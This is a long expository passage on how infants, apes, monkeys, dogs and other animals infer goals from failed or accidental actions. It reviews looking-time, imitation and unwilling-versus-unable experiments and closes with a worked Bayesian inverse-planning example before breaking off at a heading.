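The evidence comes from experiments that measure how long infants look at an event, because infants tend to look longer at something unexpected. Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Then they removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle still made the familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. A control group had seen the same jumps with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it did not block the path. These infants looked at both events for about the same time, so the movement itself cannot explain the difference.

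In another experiment, infants watched a large ball follow a small one towards a gap, go around because it was too big to fit, and disappear from view. When the researchers showed what happened next, infants looked longer if the large ball passed the small one than if it caught it, which suggests that they had inferred a chase. They had never seen the chase succeed before then, and the balls had no faces or hands.

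If 12-month-olds can see a goal in the movements of a circle, 17-month-olds may see one in the movements of a stick in Huang and Charman's videos. Infants could then complete the act by inferring a goal even when no person is present. That would support the idea that they understand failed attempts, but not Meltzoff's further claim that they apply a psychological understanding specifically to people.

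The teleological account also has trouble explaining how infants understand failed attempts. The chase was incomplete but efficient as far as infants could see. When the adult drops the loop, however, efficiency alone would suggest that the goal was to put it on the table. To infer the right goal, an infant must decide that the adult meant to approach the prong but released the loop by mistake. The dumbbell is easier, because pulling outward is the right way to separate it and only the adult's grip fails.

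### Failed reaches in the first year

Researchers can reduce the role of object knowledge by using a simpler action, such as a hand that reaches for a toy and doesn't get it. An infant then does not have to discover how two parts fit together. Woo (2023) reports in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that by about six months, infants already treat a successful reach as directed at a particular object and not at a place.

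Brandone and Wellman (2008), in *You can't always get what you want*, used looking times to test whether infants also understand unsuccessful reaches. They found that 10- and 12-month-olds recognised both successful and failed reaches as directed at a goal. In a later test of where infants looked in advance, 8-month-olds anticipated the outcome only after seeing the actor grasp and retrieve the ball. Infants may therefore learn to interpret successful actions before failed ones.

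Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward (2008), in *Do as I do*, let even younger infants, aged 7 months, choose between two toys. An adult first reached for one of the toys, which were both too far away, opening and closing her hand for five seconds. She then pushed both toys within the infant's reach. Infants chose the toy she had tried to get on 66% of trials, significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Another group saw her point at a toy, a gesture that infants of this age do not yet seem to understand as directed at an object. They chose that toy on 42% of trials, not significantly different from chance. Each group had 16 infants.

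Both toys were equally easy to pick up, so their affordances cannot explain the preference. Stimulus enhancement is a more serious alternative, because the struggling hand drew more attention to the toy than pointing did. Hamlin and colleagues argue that attention did not cause the preference. In a separate experiment with successful grasps, infants looked at the toy as much when the adult only rested the back of her hand on it as when she grasped it, but they preferred it only after a grasp. When the adult held an unsuccessful reach still, without opening and closing her hand, infants still chose that toy about twice as often as the other.

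A 7-month-old who picks the same toy as the adult has identified what she was reaching for. This makes it plausible that 18-month-olds can find a goal in a failed attempt, but it does not show that they do so in Meltzoff's test, where an infant who hangs up a loop has to imagine an arrangement that did not exist during the demonstration. Infants might understand the adult's goal in the toy task but hang up the loop because of what they learned about the objects.

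The finding that infants look ahead to the goal of an action has proved less reliable than the finding that they look longer at a surprising event. FORRT's *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt by several laboratories to reproduce one finding of looking ahead. The infants in that replication anticipated the path of the movement rather than its goal.

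Even when infants look ahead to where an action will end, that may not be why they copy it. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, tracked the eyes of 104 12-month-olds while an adult took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on. The 18 infants who later put the hat back themselves had looked ahead to the pig's head sooner than the others. But once the researchers accounted for general cognitive development, the timing of these looks no longer predicted imitation, so more advanced infants may do better at both. The hat always reached the pig, so the study does not test failed attempts directly, and with so few imitators it could have missed a modest connection.

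### Results that would separate the accounts

The most obvious missing experiment would show infants videos of the same failed attempts with and without the adult visible. If infants were much more likely to begin with the target act when they could see the adult, object movement alone could not explain their success. If seeing the adult made no difference in a large sample, there would be little reason to think infants read a person's intention in this task, though they might still see a goal in the moving objects.

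A test could separate inferring the adult's goal from learning about the objects by using objects that suggest one act while the adult attempts another. Suppose an adult tries to drop beads into a red cup, but a visible obstacle deflects them so that they touch the rim of an identical blue cup and fall to the table. An infant who responds to the contact should put the beads in the blue cup, while one who responds to the adult's goal should put them in the red cup. Another group would have to see the adult look at and reach towards the red cup without trying to put anything in it, to check that attention to the cup is not enough to make infants choose it.

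A preference for the red cup would still not show that infants attribute an intention, since the teleological account predicts it too. Showing that requires a test in which the adult has a false belief. For example, an adult could learn that the left of two identical boxes contains a buzzer and then leave the room. While the infant watches, someone moves the buzzer to the right-hand box. The adult returns and tries to press the button on the left-hand box, but misses. An infant who considers only the action and the actual situation should press the left-hand button, because that is what the adult was trying to press. An infant who understands that the adult wants to hear the buzzer and believes it is still in the left-hand box has a reason to press the right-hand button.

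Researchers can also keep the movements the same and change only what the adult says, such as "There!" after one action and "Whoops!" after another.

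## How do toddlers tell an accident from an attempt?

Suppose an adult pulls a handle on a box and says "Whoops!", then spins a wheel and says "There!", and a puppet pops up in a window. Unlike in the loop-and-prong test, the toddler sees both actions completed and sees the result. But a toddler who wants to see the puppet again still has to work out which action the adult meant to do, and so which one to copy.

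This setup avoids a weakness of the failed-attempt test. Researchers can say "There!" after the handle for half of the children and after the wheel for the other half. On average, the "There!" actions and the other actions are then equally easy to discover from the toys, and the adult's handling draws equal attention to both. If children still copy the "There!" actions more often, the difference must come from how the adult marked the actions, not from affordances or stimulus enhancement.

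In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested 20 infants. An adult performed two actions on each toy, and the toy then did something interesting. She said "There!" after actions meant to look intentional and "Whoops!" after actions meant to look accidental. The accident came first in some demonstrations and second in others, and in the rest both actions were intentional. The infants then tried to make the toy work. Overall, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. Carpenter and her colleagues concluded that infants under 18 months may understand something about other people's intentions.

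### Words, voice or face?

An adult who says "Whoops!" gives at least three clues. The word may be familiar, the voice sounds surprised or dissatisfied, and the face may show the same feeling. Meltzoff's demonstrations included none of these clues.

Sakkalou (2007), in *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, tried to separate the clues. She began by repeating the experiment with 22 English-speaking infants aged 14 to 18 months, leaving out the demonstrations in which both actions were intended. Each infant saw her demonstrate four toys, twice each, and had a turn after every demonstration.

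She then tested 41 infants of about the same age with two Greek words, "ochi" and "nato", in place of the English ones. Half heard "nato" in a satisfied tone and "ochi" in a dissatisfied, surprised one, and the other half heard the reverse, so the infants could rely only on tone of voice. They again preferred the intended actions, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the infants who had heard English.

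Sakkalou kept her expression positive but neutral throughout. To check whether her face or hands revealed which actions were accidental, a coder watched a sample of the recordings without sound and tried to identify the accidents. The coder was right 58% of the time in the English experiment and 48% in the Greek one, which is close to chance.

In a later experiment, she removed the face by showing infants videos of only an arm and hand. The hand moved in the same neutral way for both kinds of action, and a recorded Greek word followed each action. Infants aged 16 to 18 months still copied the intended actions more often. The table shows infants' responses in each of her copying experiments, as a percentage of their turns.

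| Demonstration | Infants | Only the intended action | Only the accidental action | Both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, English words, 14 to 18 months | 22 | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| Live, Greek words, 14 to 18 months | 41 | 52% | 25% | 22% |
| Video, Greek words, 16 to 18 months | 20 | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Video, Greek words, 14 months | 20 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Video, two equally positive tones, 17 to 18 months | 19 | 29% | 28% | 42% |

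Infants of about 16 months and older therefore need neither a familiar word nor a face to tell an accident from an attempt. Sakkalou cites a 2005 study by Olineck and Poulin-Dubois as evidence that infants can also use facial cues to infer intentions. She expected the voice to be more useful because voices had influenced infants' behaviour more than faces had in earlier experiments on how infants respond to adults' emotions.

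Infants also seem to expect people to act in line with their feelings about an object. In an experiment that Sakkalou describes, 14-month-olds watched an adult look happily at one of two toy cats. A curtain closed, then opened to show her holding either that cat or the other one. Infants looked longer when she held the other one, which suggests they had expected her to pick up the cat she liked. In this experiment the adult showed her emotion before she acted, whereas "Whoops!" comes after an action, so the child has to reinterpret what has already happened.

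### Copying whatever came last

The toy's puppet always appeared after the second action, so an infant could ignore the adult's voice and repeat whichever action came just before the puppet. This strategy leads to the intended action when the accident comes first and to the accidental one when the accident comes second. Because each infant saw both orders equally often, the strategy cannot produce an overall preference for intended actions, but it can make the preference look much stronger in one order than in the other.

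In the video experiment with the older infants, their preference for the intended action over the accidental one was significant only when the accident came first, if all the toys were included. On one toy, most infants had tried only the more noticeable of the two actions. When Sakkalou left that toy out, the preference was significant in both orders. Even then, infants who had seen the accident second did both actions on about a third of their turns, starting with the accidental one.

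The 14-month-olds did less well. When the accident came first, they performed only the intended action on 45% of their turns and only the accidental one on 24%. When it came second, the figures were 38% and 31%. Neither difference was significant, so it is unclear whether infants of this age used the tone of voice when choosing a single action. When turns on which they did both are included, they performed more intended actions than accidental ones in total, but this difference was only just significant.

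Infants could also have learned which action to perform from their own attempts. The toy worked only if the infant performed the intended action, so an infant who began with the accidental one saw nothing happen and had a reason to try something else on the next turn. To rule this out, Sakkalou looked at the first turn in the Greek experiment. Among the older infants, 63% performed only the intended action and 15% only the accidental one, so they had understood the difference before getting any feedback from the toy. The younger infants showed no significant preference on the first turn.

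In the Greek experiment, Sakkalou divided the children into two age groups at around 16 months. Only the older group had a significant preference across all turns, but the difference between the groups was not significant, so the result doesn't show that the ability appears at around that age.

### Is "Whoops!" just a signal not to copy?

Toddlers hear "Whoops!" when milk spills or a plate breaks, and may learn that the word marks actions to avoid. They would then copy fewer accidental actions, even without considering what the adult meant to do. In the terms used earlier, "Whoops!" would turn an action into a negative demonstration.

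The Greek experiment shows that the word itself is not essential, but infants could have learned the same rule for a tone of voice. The satisfied tone sounded more pleasant than the dissatisfied one, so infants could have copied the action that came with the more pleasant sound.

Sakkalou tested this possibility with two recordings of "nato" that adults had rated as equally positive. She expected the one with a rising and falling pitch to sound intentional and the one with a rising pitch to sound accidental. With these recordings, the preference for the intended action disappeared. The infants, who were 17 to 18 months old, performed only the intended action on 29% of their turns and only the accidental one on 28%.

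That result fits the simpler explanation, but two features of the experiment weaken the evidence. Infants heard the same word after both actions, and Sakkalou suggests they may have paid more attention to the word than to the tone because children that age are busy learning words. The recordings also reversed some of the vocal differences from the live Greek experiment, so that the longer and higher-pitched sounds came with the accidental actions instead of the intended ones. Infants who had learned from everyday life how a satisfied adult sounds might well have found the recordings confusing.

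Sakkalou and Merideth Gattis published experiments with English and Greek words in *Infants infer intentions from prosody* (2012). They concluded that infants need neither words nor facial cues to infer intentions, according to Medical Xpress' *English or Greek, toddlers watch the tone* (2012). The British Psychological Society argued that the two tones are more complex than approval and disapproval, which might be why only the older toddlers could tell them apart. Even babies distinguish pleasant from unpleasant voices, so if infants were responding only to approval and disapproval, we might expect the younger ones to succeed too. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because the younger infants may have had trouble remembering two actions rather than interpreting the voice.

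Children may also have treated "Whoops!" as information about the toy. *Children's Use of Intentionality Cues in Verb Learning*, an article in a student research journal, suggests children might have known that the "Whoops!" action would not make the toy work. The adult in Sakkalou's experiments asked, "Can you make it work?", so children had good reason to look for the action that caused the result.

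An experiment with twelve 14-month-olds supports this idea. Sakkalou showed them a video of two actions followed by the puppet, up to ten times. She then showed them only one of the actions, without any voice, again followed by the puppet. Infants looked for an average of 13.6 seconds when the accidental action made the puppet appear and 7.7 seconds when the intended one did. They seem to have expected the accidental action not to work. A rule against copying would not create that expectation, because it doesn't cover what makes the puppet appear. But infants who had only learned to associate one action with an unpleasant tone might also have been surprised to see something nice follow it, and with so few infants the result needs repeating.

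A child who believes that the "Whoops!" action does not work the toy must still have inferred this from the adult's reaction. The child might reason that people choose actions that bring about what they want, so an action the adult did not choose is probably unnecessary. This reasoning requires the child only to see one action as directed at a goal and the other as not, so Carpenter and her colleagues' result is better evidence that infants track goals than that they attribute intentions.

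*Distinguishing intentional from accidental actions in orangutans* (1998) describes a test that required no copying. An experimenter marked one box on purpose and another by accident. Orangutans, chimpanzees and 3-year-old children all tended to choose the box marked on purpose, and the children did so most reliably. A rule about which actions to copy cannot explain these choices, but a general tendency to avoid anything involved in an accident could. The children were also about twice as old as the infants in the copying experiments, so their success does not show what an 18-month-old understands.

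A better test for toddlers would have the adult say "Whoops!" after a failed attempt, such as dropping the loop beside the prong. A child who has learned only to avoid whatever comes with that word should be less likely to hang up the loop than a child who saw the same drop in silence. A child who understands that the drop was a mistake should be at least as likely to hang it up as the child who heard nothing, because "Whoops!" confirms that the adult wanted something else.

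### What a larger sample adds

All of these experiments were small. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) collected information about more than 1,000 children up to 47 months old. Their inventory has 21 yes-or-no questions for parents, including whether the child understands what it means for others to make mistakes, such as dropping a plate by accident. From the parents' answers, the researchers estimated that a quarter of children understand this at 16 to 17 months, half at 18 to 19 months and three quarters at 22 to 23 months. Parents said that children became aware of their own mistakes earlier, half of them at 12 to 13 months.

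These estimates suggest that the ability spreads gradually among children during the second year, which fits Sakkalou's weaker results at 14 months. But parents could answer "yes" based on many different behaviors. A child might seem to understand mistakes by looking up when someone says "Whoops!" or by fetching a cloth.

Hoicka and colleagues checked the questionnaire against children's behaviour by giving 84 children 11 short tasks, including a version of the "Whoops!" test. The experimenter flapped the top of a box and said "Whoops!", then pressed a purple button and said "There!" The flap opened to reveal a fish. Children passed if they copied the button press but not the flapping.

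Performance on the "Whoops!" task had a correlation of .78 with the total score, the highest of the 11 tasks. The study's design would have produced a high correlation whether or not the task measures something central to understanding people. The children ranged from 3 months to almost 4 years old, and older children do better at nearly everything. The tasks also ran from easiest to hardest, and the session ended after three clear failures in a row. The "Whoops!" task came seventh, so babies who stopped before it scored nothing on it and had low totals too.

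This version is also easier to pass for the wrong reason. The accident always came first, so a child who repeated the last action before the fish appeared would pass. A child who found the button more interesting than the flap would also pass, because the experimenter never swapped the two actions.

The questionnaire as a whole is reliable. When 46 parents completed it again about a month later, the two scores had a correlation of .93, or .79 after accounting for age, and pairs of parents agreed closely about the same child. Those figures describe the total score, and do not show whether a toddler who passes the "Whoops!" test would pass it again a week later. Scores on the questionnaire and the tasks had a correlation of .75, but this fell to .41 once Hoicka and colleagues accounted for age. Much of the agreement between parents and experimenters therefore reflects older children scoring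 higher on both measures.

Copying tests also require a toddler to remember two actions, choose one and carry it out. In a less demanding test, an adult offers a toy and then either drops it by accident or deliberately holds it back, and researchers watch how the infant reacts.

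## Do infants and other animals tell "unwilling" from "unable"?

In the unwilling-or-unable test, an adult hands toys to a baby one after another, then either teasingly pulls one back or accidentally drops it. A baby who responds only to outcomes should react the same way to both. But if the baby sees that the adult who dropped the toy was trying to hand it over, the baby has a reason to wait, because the adult will probably try again.

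The unwilling adult achieves her goal of keeping the toy, while the unable adult tries to give it to the infant and fails. Researchers measure the infant's patience from signs such as reaching, banging and looking away. Animals can take the same test with food instead of toys, and they can also show impatience by walking away.

Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, tested infants aged 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. The unwilling adult, for example, teased the infant with a toy or played with it herself, while the unable adult dropped it by accident. According to Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) in *Unwilling or unable?*, the infants aged 9 months and older reached for the toy and looked away more often when the adult was unwilling. The 6-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart.

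Infants therefore pass this test at least three months before they complete acts they have only seen someone try and fail to do. That makes sense, because the earlier handovers have shown them what the adult is trying to do. But infants may reach more for a toy waved in front of them than for one lying out of reach on the table, whatever they think the adult wants.

### From chimpanzees to parrots

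Call and Tomasello (2008) recount that they once concluded from the evidence that chimpanzees use past experience to predict what others will do, without understanding the goals behind it. By 2005, Tomasello and colleagues had accepted that some nonhuman primates understand more about intentional action than researchers had believed.

One experiment behind this change comes from *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Call, Hare and colleagues, 2004). A person repeatedly passed fruit to zoo chimpanzees through a small opening in a transparent panel, but on some trials he didn't hand it over. When he was unwilling, he stared at the food without giving it, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that the researchers matched each of these three actions to two unable ones, with much the same food movement and gaze. For teasing, one match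 was accidentally dropping the food on the way to the chimpanzee.

Overall, the chimpanzees did more to get the food and left sooner when the person was unwilling to give it than when he was unable to. According to Völter and colleagues, however, they begged and protested more when he teased them than when an obstacle stopped him, but not significantly more than when he dropped the food. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsy drops, but not significantly sooner than when there was an obstacle.

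Other researchers have since tried the test on more distant relatives. The table gives the results for teasing, clumsy dropping and blocked handovers, in which a barrier stops the food from reaching the animal.

| Animal | Number | Unable conditions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 12 | Clumsy, blocked | Left sooner after teasing than after clumsy drops |
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | Clumsy, blocked | Left sooner after teasing than after clumsy drops |
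| Horses | 21 | Clumsy, blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and clumsy drops |
| Tonkean macaques | 15 | Blocked | Grabbed more and begged less after teasing |
| African grey parrots | 3 | Blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and blocked handovers |

These samples are small, and three parrots can show that a response is possible but not how common it is. The missing clumsy condition also matters, since an animal visibly separated from the food by a barrier may grab less simply because it sees that grabbing won't work.

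The species also showed the distinction in different ways, so it is hard to say in advance what behavior would count as failing to make it. The macaques begged less from the unwilling person, whereas the chimpanzees begged and protested more when teased than when an obstacle was in the way. A researcher could explain either pattern afterwards, by saying that animals don't bother to beg from someone unwilling or that they beg harder to change his mind. Researchers can avoid such after-the-fact explanations by preregistering their predictions.

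### Have the animals learned which movements bring food?

Captive animals have watched people feed them thousands of times, so they could have learned that a hand jerking backwards means no food, while food falling from a hand often ends up on the floor where they can eat it. An animal that had learned this would wait longer for a clumsy person than for a teasing one without considering what either was trying to do. It might also rely on where the person looks, or on how close the food comes.

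Call and colleagues' matched actions reduce these differences but can't remove them. For example, a dropped piece of fruit leaves the person's hand, while a withdrawn piece stays in it. If the two movements were identical, the chimpanzees couldn't tell that one was an accident.

Phillips, Barnes and colleagues (2009) used a different control with their capuchins, replacing the person's hands with inanimate rods that performed the same actions. The monkeys left sooner when a person was unwilling than when she was unable, but the difference disappeared with the rods. The movement of the food alone therefore cannot explain the monkeys' behaviour. However, captive monkeys have much more experience of being fed by hands than by rods, so they could have learned rules that apply only to hands. Like Meltzoff's mechanical pincers, this control shows that having a person perform the actions makes a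 difference, but it doesn't show why.

In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested macaques with a distracted person as well as an unwilling and an unable one. The macaques begged more from the distracted and unable people than from the unwilling one, and grabbed more at food in the unwilling person's hand. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the monkeys used the person's movements and other cues, along with the physical constraints, to predict whether they were likely to get food. On this interpretation, the macaques track goals and need not attribute intentions.

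### Dogs that can walk round the barrier, and dogs that can't

The worry about learned rules is greatest for pet dogs, which people feed, tease and train every day. In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tested 51 dogs separated from the experimenter by a transparent partition. She passed food through a gap, then pulled a piece back, dropped it or could not pass it because the gap was blocked. Each time, the food ended up on the floor on her side, where the dogs could reach it by walking round the partition.

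Schünemann and colleagues predicted that dogs would hesitate to take food the experimenter meant to keep. On average, a dog spent 43% of its total waiting time in the unwilling condition, 32% in the clumsy one and 25% in the blocked one. Of the 17 times dogs sat or lay down, 11 were in the unwilling condition. Dogs may do this to appease someone, or because people often reward them for it.

Völter and colleagues point out that the experimenter also said "ha-ha!" when teasing, "oops!" when clumsy and "oh!" when the gap was blocked. The dogs may have responded to these sounds, which is the same problem that "Whoops!" raised with toddlers. Food on the floor may also attract a dog that has often been allowed to eat what people drop.

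Völter and colleagues addressed both problems. In their first experiment, a fence kept 48 dogs away from the experimenter, who passed slices of sausage through a hole in a panel. She wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing during the test trials. When she dropped the sausage, it rolled down a ramp towards her, out of the dog's reach. Each dog had four 30-second trials of teasing, four of clumsiness and four with the holes covered. The dogs got no food in any of these trials, so they could not have learned during them that one kind of failure led to food more often than another.

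Waiting had the opposite meaning in this experiment, because a dog that could not fetch the food itself had a reason to stay near the hole if it expected the experimenter to succeed. As Völter and colleagues had predicted before the experiment, dogs spent more time away from the panel, looked away more often and sat or lay down for longer when the experimenter was teasing than when she was clumsy.

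Human coders might unconsciously score the videos in favour of the prediction, so the researchers also used machine learning to track each dog in three dimensions. They marked the snout, the head and two points on the tail in a sample of video frames, then trained software to find these points in recordings from eight cameras. The tracking confirmed that dogs roamed over more of the room and visited their owners more often during teasing. The dogs also held their tails further to the right during clumsy trials, a direction that earlier studies had linked with things dogs want to approach. However, a dog following a learned rule would move about the room in the same way as one that understood the experimenter's goal.

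The blocked condition helps test whether dogs had learned to give up when a hand withdraws food. The experimenter pressed the sausage against the cover as if trying to push it through, then drew it back just as she did when teasing. If dogs had learned to give up at this movement, they should have waited less in the blocked and teasing conditions than in the clumsy one. They did, and they spent even more time away from the panel when the holes were covered than when the experimenter teased them. A simple division between unwilling and unable does not predict this order.

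However, a dog has good reason to leave a covered hole even if it knows that the person is trying, because the food can't come through. Dogs spent more time at the wire fence beside the experimenter in this condition, perhaps because they were looking for another way to get the sausage or could smell it better there. Only the time they spent sitting or lying down differed from the unwilling condition in both unable conditions, and researchers disagree about what that behaviour means.

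In a second experiment, with 48 new dogs, the teasing experimenter moved her hand back and down, so the movement looked more like a drop. The dogs still spent more time away and more time sitting or lying down than with the clumsy experimenter. The effect therefore replicated when the movements were more alike, but the sausage still left the hand only in the clumsy condition. Völter and colleagues conclude that dogs act as if they understand the experimenter's intentions, but leave open whether dogs represent those intentions.

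### Does a dog remember who was trying?

A rule about hand movements would help a dog only while the hands are moving, but a dog that has worked out that one person wants to feed it and another does not might also treat them differently later. Völter and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where one person did all the teasing and another did all the fumbling. Afterwards both people stood still, and the dogs could approach either one. Of the 47 dogs that made a choice, 47% went first to the clumsy person, which is close to chance. When the two people then pointed at different bowls, dogs chose the clumsy person's bowl 46% of the time.

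The dogs showed no overall preference between the teasing person and the clumsy one, but they may still have noticed the difference. Both people had successfully fed each dog the same number of times, and those successes may have outweighed the failures. Some dogs may have approached the teasing person to appease her while others preferred the clumsy one, so that the two tendencies cancelled out.

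Dogs often fail to show a preference in easier tests too. *Do dogs form reputations of humans?* tested whether dogs prefer a person who gave food to one who refused it. Dolan (2025) reports in *Pet dogs fail to favor generous people over selfish ones in tests* that dogs of all ages showed no consistent preference for the generous person, whether they had dealt with the two people directly or only watched them with another dog. Since dogs don't reliably choose between a generous person and a selfish one, their failure to prefer a clumsy person over a teasing one is weak evidence about whether they understand that someone is trying to do something.

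In *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether dogs work out why someone failed. They adapted an experiment in which infants watched two adults try to make a toy play a sound, then failed to make it work themselves. If one adult had always succeeded and the other had always failed, infants tended to hand the toy to a parent, as though they needed someone more competent. If both adults had the same mix of successes and failures, infants were more likely to reach for a different toy, as though the first one was faulty.

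The dogs watched two people try to open two gates. In the first experiment, 20 dogs saw one person open both gates and the other open neither, which suggested that the person was at fault. In the second, another 20 dogs saw both people open the same gate and fail at the other, which suggested that the gate was at fault. Each person then stood beside a gate, and the owner called the dog from the other side. The dogs did not reliably go to the competent person in the first experiment or to the working gate in the second.

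All the people at the gates were trying, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence from teasing and clumsiness. A dog may respond to signs that someone is making an effort without working out what is stopping them. The experiment was also demanding, since each dog had to remember four attempts and made only two choices.

### Apes that watch someone fail

The unwilling-or-unable test measures what an animal expects from a person. Researchers have also given apes versions of Meltzoff's test.

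Myowa-Yamakoshi and Matsuzawa (2000), in *Imitation of Intentional Manipulatory Actions in Chimpanzees*, had a person either open a container or try and fail. The chimpanzees did about as well after watching the failures as after watching the successes. But apes like to open containers, and watching someone pull at a lid may be enough to show them where to pull. Researchers who study copying in chimpanzees have since cited the experiment as evidence of emulation.

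Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) separated actions from results more carefully in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*. Chimpanzees and children watched a member of their own species demonstrate a tube that could come apart in the middle or open at the ends. One group saw only the actions, which did not open the tube, another saw only the opened tube, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The children often copied the actions, but the chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result. A failed attempt does not show the result, which is the information the chimpanzees used most.

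Three young chimpanzees raised by humans did better. In *The Emergence of Social Cognition in Three Young Chimpanzees*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2005) found that, like human infants, they completed acts they had only seen an adult try to perform. Their years among people and human objects may have taught them to attend to what people do, or just made them better at handling such objects. A sample of three can't show what chimpanzees in general would do.

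The objection Huang and colleagues raised about infants also applies to apes. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) point out that most research on copying in apes uses physical problems, which an animal can solve by learning how the apparatus moves.

### Noticing an attempt without finishing it

An ape that waits for a clumsy person to feed it might still not hang the loop on the prong in Meltzoff's test. In the feeding test, the ape already knows what the person is trying to do, because he has just done it several times. It wants the same result and only has to stay where it is. With the loop, the ape must work out an arrangement it has never seen and have some reason to produce it. Hanging a loop on a prong is no use to an ape, but human infants seem to enjoy doing what adults do.

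Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, makes a general case for separating ability from motivation. He writes that chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for some social and cultural behaviours that they do not perform in everyday life. They may also have the cognitive basis for completing failed acts but not do so, especially since they sometimes fetch an object that a person is struggling to reach.

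Training can give an animal a motive to copy people. Völter and colleagues describe a dog whose owner had taught it to copy human actions on command. When a person mimed jumping over an imaginary hurdle, the dog went to a real hurdle some distance away and jumped over it. The dog may have understood what the person was pretending to do, or associated the movement with the place where dogs usually jump.

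A better test for apes would adapt the one proposed earlier for infants, in which beads meant for a red cup hit a blue one. The ape would get food for putting the beads in either cup, but an ape that follows the person's goal should still choose the red one. Researchers could also test whether the same apes wait longer for a clumsy person than for a teasing one, to see whether the apes that notice when a person is trying are the ones that use this to decide what to do.

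## How can a goal be calculated from actions that missed it?

An observer who sees a demonstrator drop a loop three times, and then hangs it up, has to infer a result that never occurred. Inverse planning makes this inference by calculation. The observer lists the demonstrator's possible goals, estimates how probable the three drops would be under each one, and weights that probability by how plausible the goal seemed beforehand.

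### From goals to actions and back

The prior is the probability that the observer assigns to each goal before the demonstrator acts. An observer who has often seen people hang keys on hooks will assign a fairly high prior to hanging something on the prong, while one who has never seen a hook may assign it a prior of almost zero.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if the demonstrator had a particular goal. To learn from a failure, the observer has to treat better actions for a goal as more probable but not certain. An observer who expected perfect performance would rule out the prong as the goal after seeing the loop dropped once. If the observer instead saw no connection between goals and actions, a drop would be equally probable under every goal, and the observer would learn nothing from it.

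The softmax formula does this:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The value measures how well the action serves the goal, for example as the negative of the effort the person can expect to spend reaching it. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum covers only the choice set, so the observer also has to know what the person was able to do.

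The parameter β sets how reliably the observer assumes a person chooses better options. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit of value. At β = 0, the person picks each option half the time. At β = 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time, and at β = 5, more than 99%. Researchers often call someone who acts this way "Boltzmann-rational", after a formula of the same shape in physics.

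Bayes' rule then reverses the direction, from actions back to goals:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions)

The last term is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares two goals. The odds between them after the demonstration are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

### Three drops and a prong

In an invented example, the prong is at 0 cm on a horizontal ruler, and the adult's three attempts land the loop at −2, +2 and 0 cm. The third misses because the adult lets go too low. The observer assumes that a person aiming at a target misses it by a random amount that follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so about two thirds of attempts land within 2 cm of the target. This bell curve is a softmax in which the value of a landing point is minus the square of its distance from the target, and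 β is 1 ÷ (2 × 2²), or 1/8.

The rival explanation is that the adult is dropping the loop carelessly and could have let go anywhere along 40 cm. Each landing point then has a probability density of 1/40, or 0.025 per centimetre. If the adult is aiming at the prong, the density is 0.199 per centimetre at the prong and 0.121 at 2 cm away. The table starts from a prior of 1 in 10 that the adult wants the loop on the prong.

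| Drop | Landing point | Density if aiming at the prong | Density if careless | Ratio | Probability of the prong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 cm | 0.121 | 0.025 | 4.8 | 0.35 |
| Second | +2 cm | 0.121 | 0.025 | 4.8 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0 cm | 0.199 | 0.025 | 8.0 | 0.95 |

The three ratios, multiplied together before rounding, favour the prong by about 187 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the final odds are about 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. Each failed drop made the prong more probable as the goal, because careless drops would seldom land so close to it. A loop that landed more than about 4 cm away would have made the prong less probable.

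The adult might also have been aiming at a spot 2 cm to the left. After the first drop, this is the better explanation by about 1.6 to 1. Over all three drops, the squared distances add up to 8 from the prong and 20 from the spot on the left, so the prong is the better explanation by exp((20 − 8) ÷ 8), or about 4.5 to 1. If all three loops had landed 2 cm to the left, the totals would have been 12 and 0, favoring the spot by the same 4.5 to 1. The single target that best fits a set of misses is the average of where they landed, so misses scattered around a point are evidence that the adult was aiming there.

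The observer can conclude more when the demonstrator's aim is better. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, the advantage over the spot on the left shrinks to about 1.5 to 1. With 1 cm, it grows to about 400 to 1, because someone with aim that good would hardly ever miss by the 4 cm between the spot and the second loop.

The prong and the place on the table directly beneath it are both at 0 on the ruler, so the observer needs other information to distinguish them. This can come from the prior, if the observer knows that people hang loops on prongs, and from the rest of the movement. Lifting a loop to the height of the prong wastes effort if the goal is to put it on the table, so the softmax formula gives the lift a low probability under that goal. The observer can therefore still expect people to be efficient without concluding that the adult wanted the loop to fall, which was the difficulty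 for the teleological account.

### When good aim would not have helped

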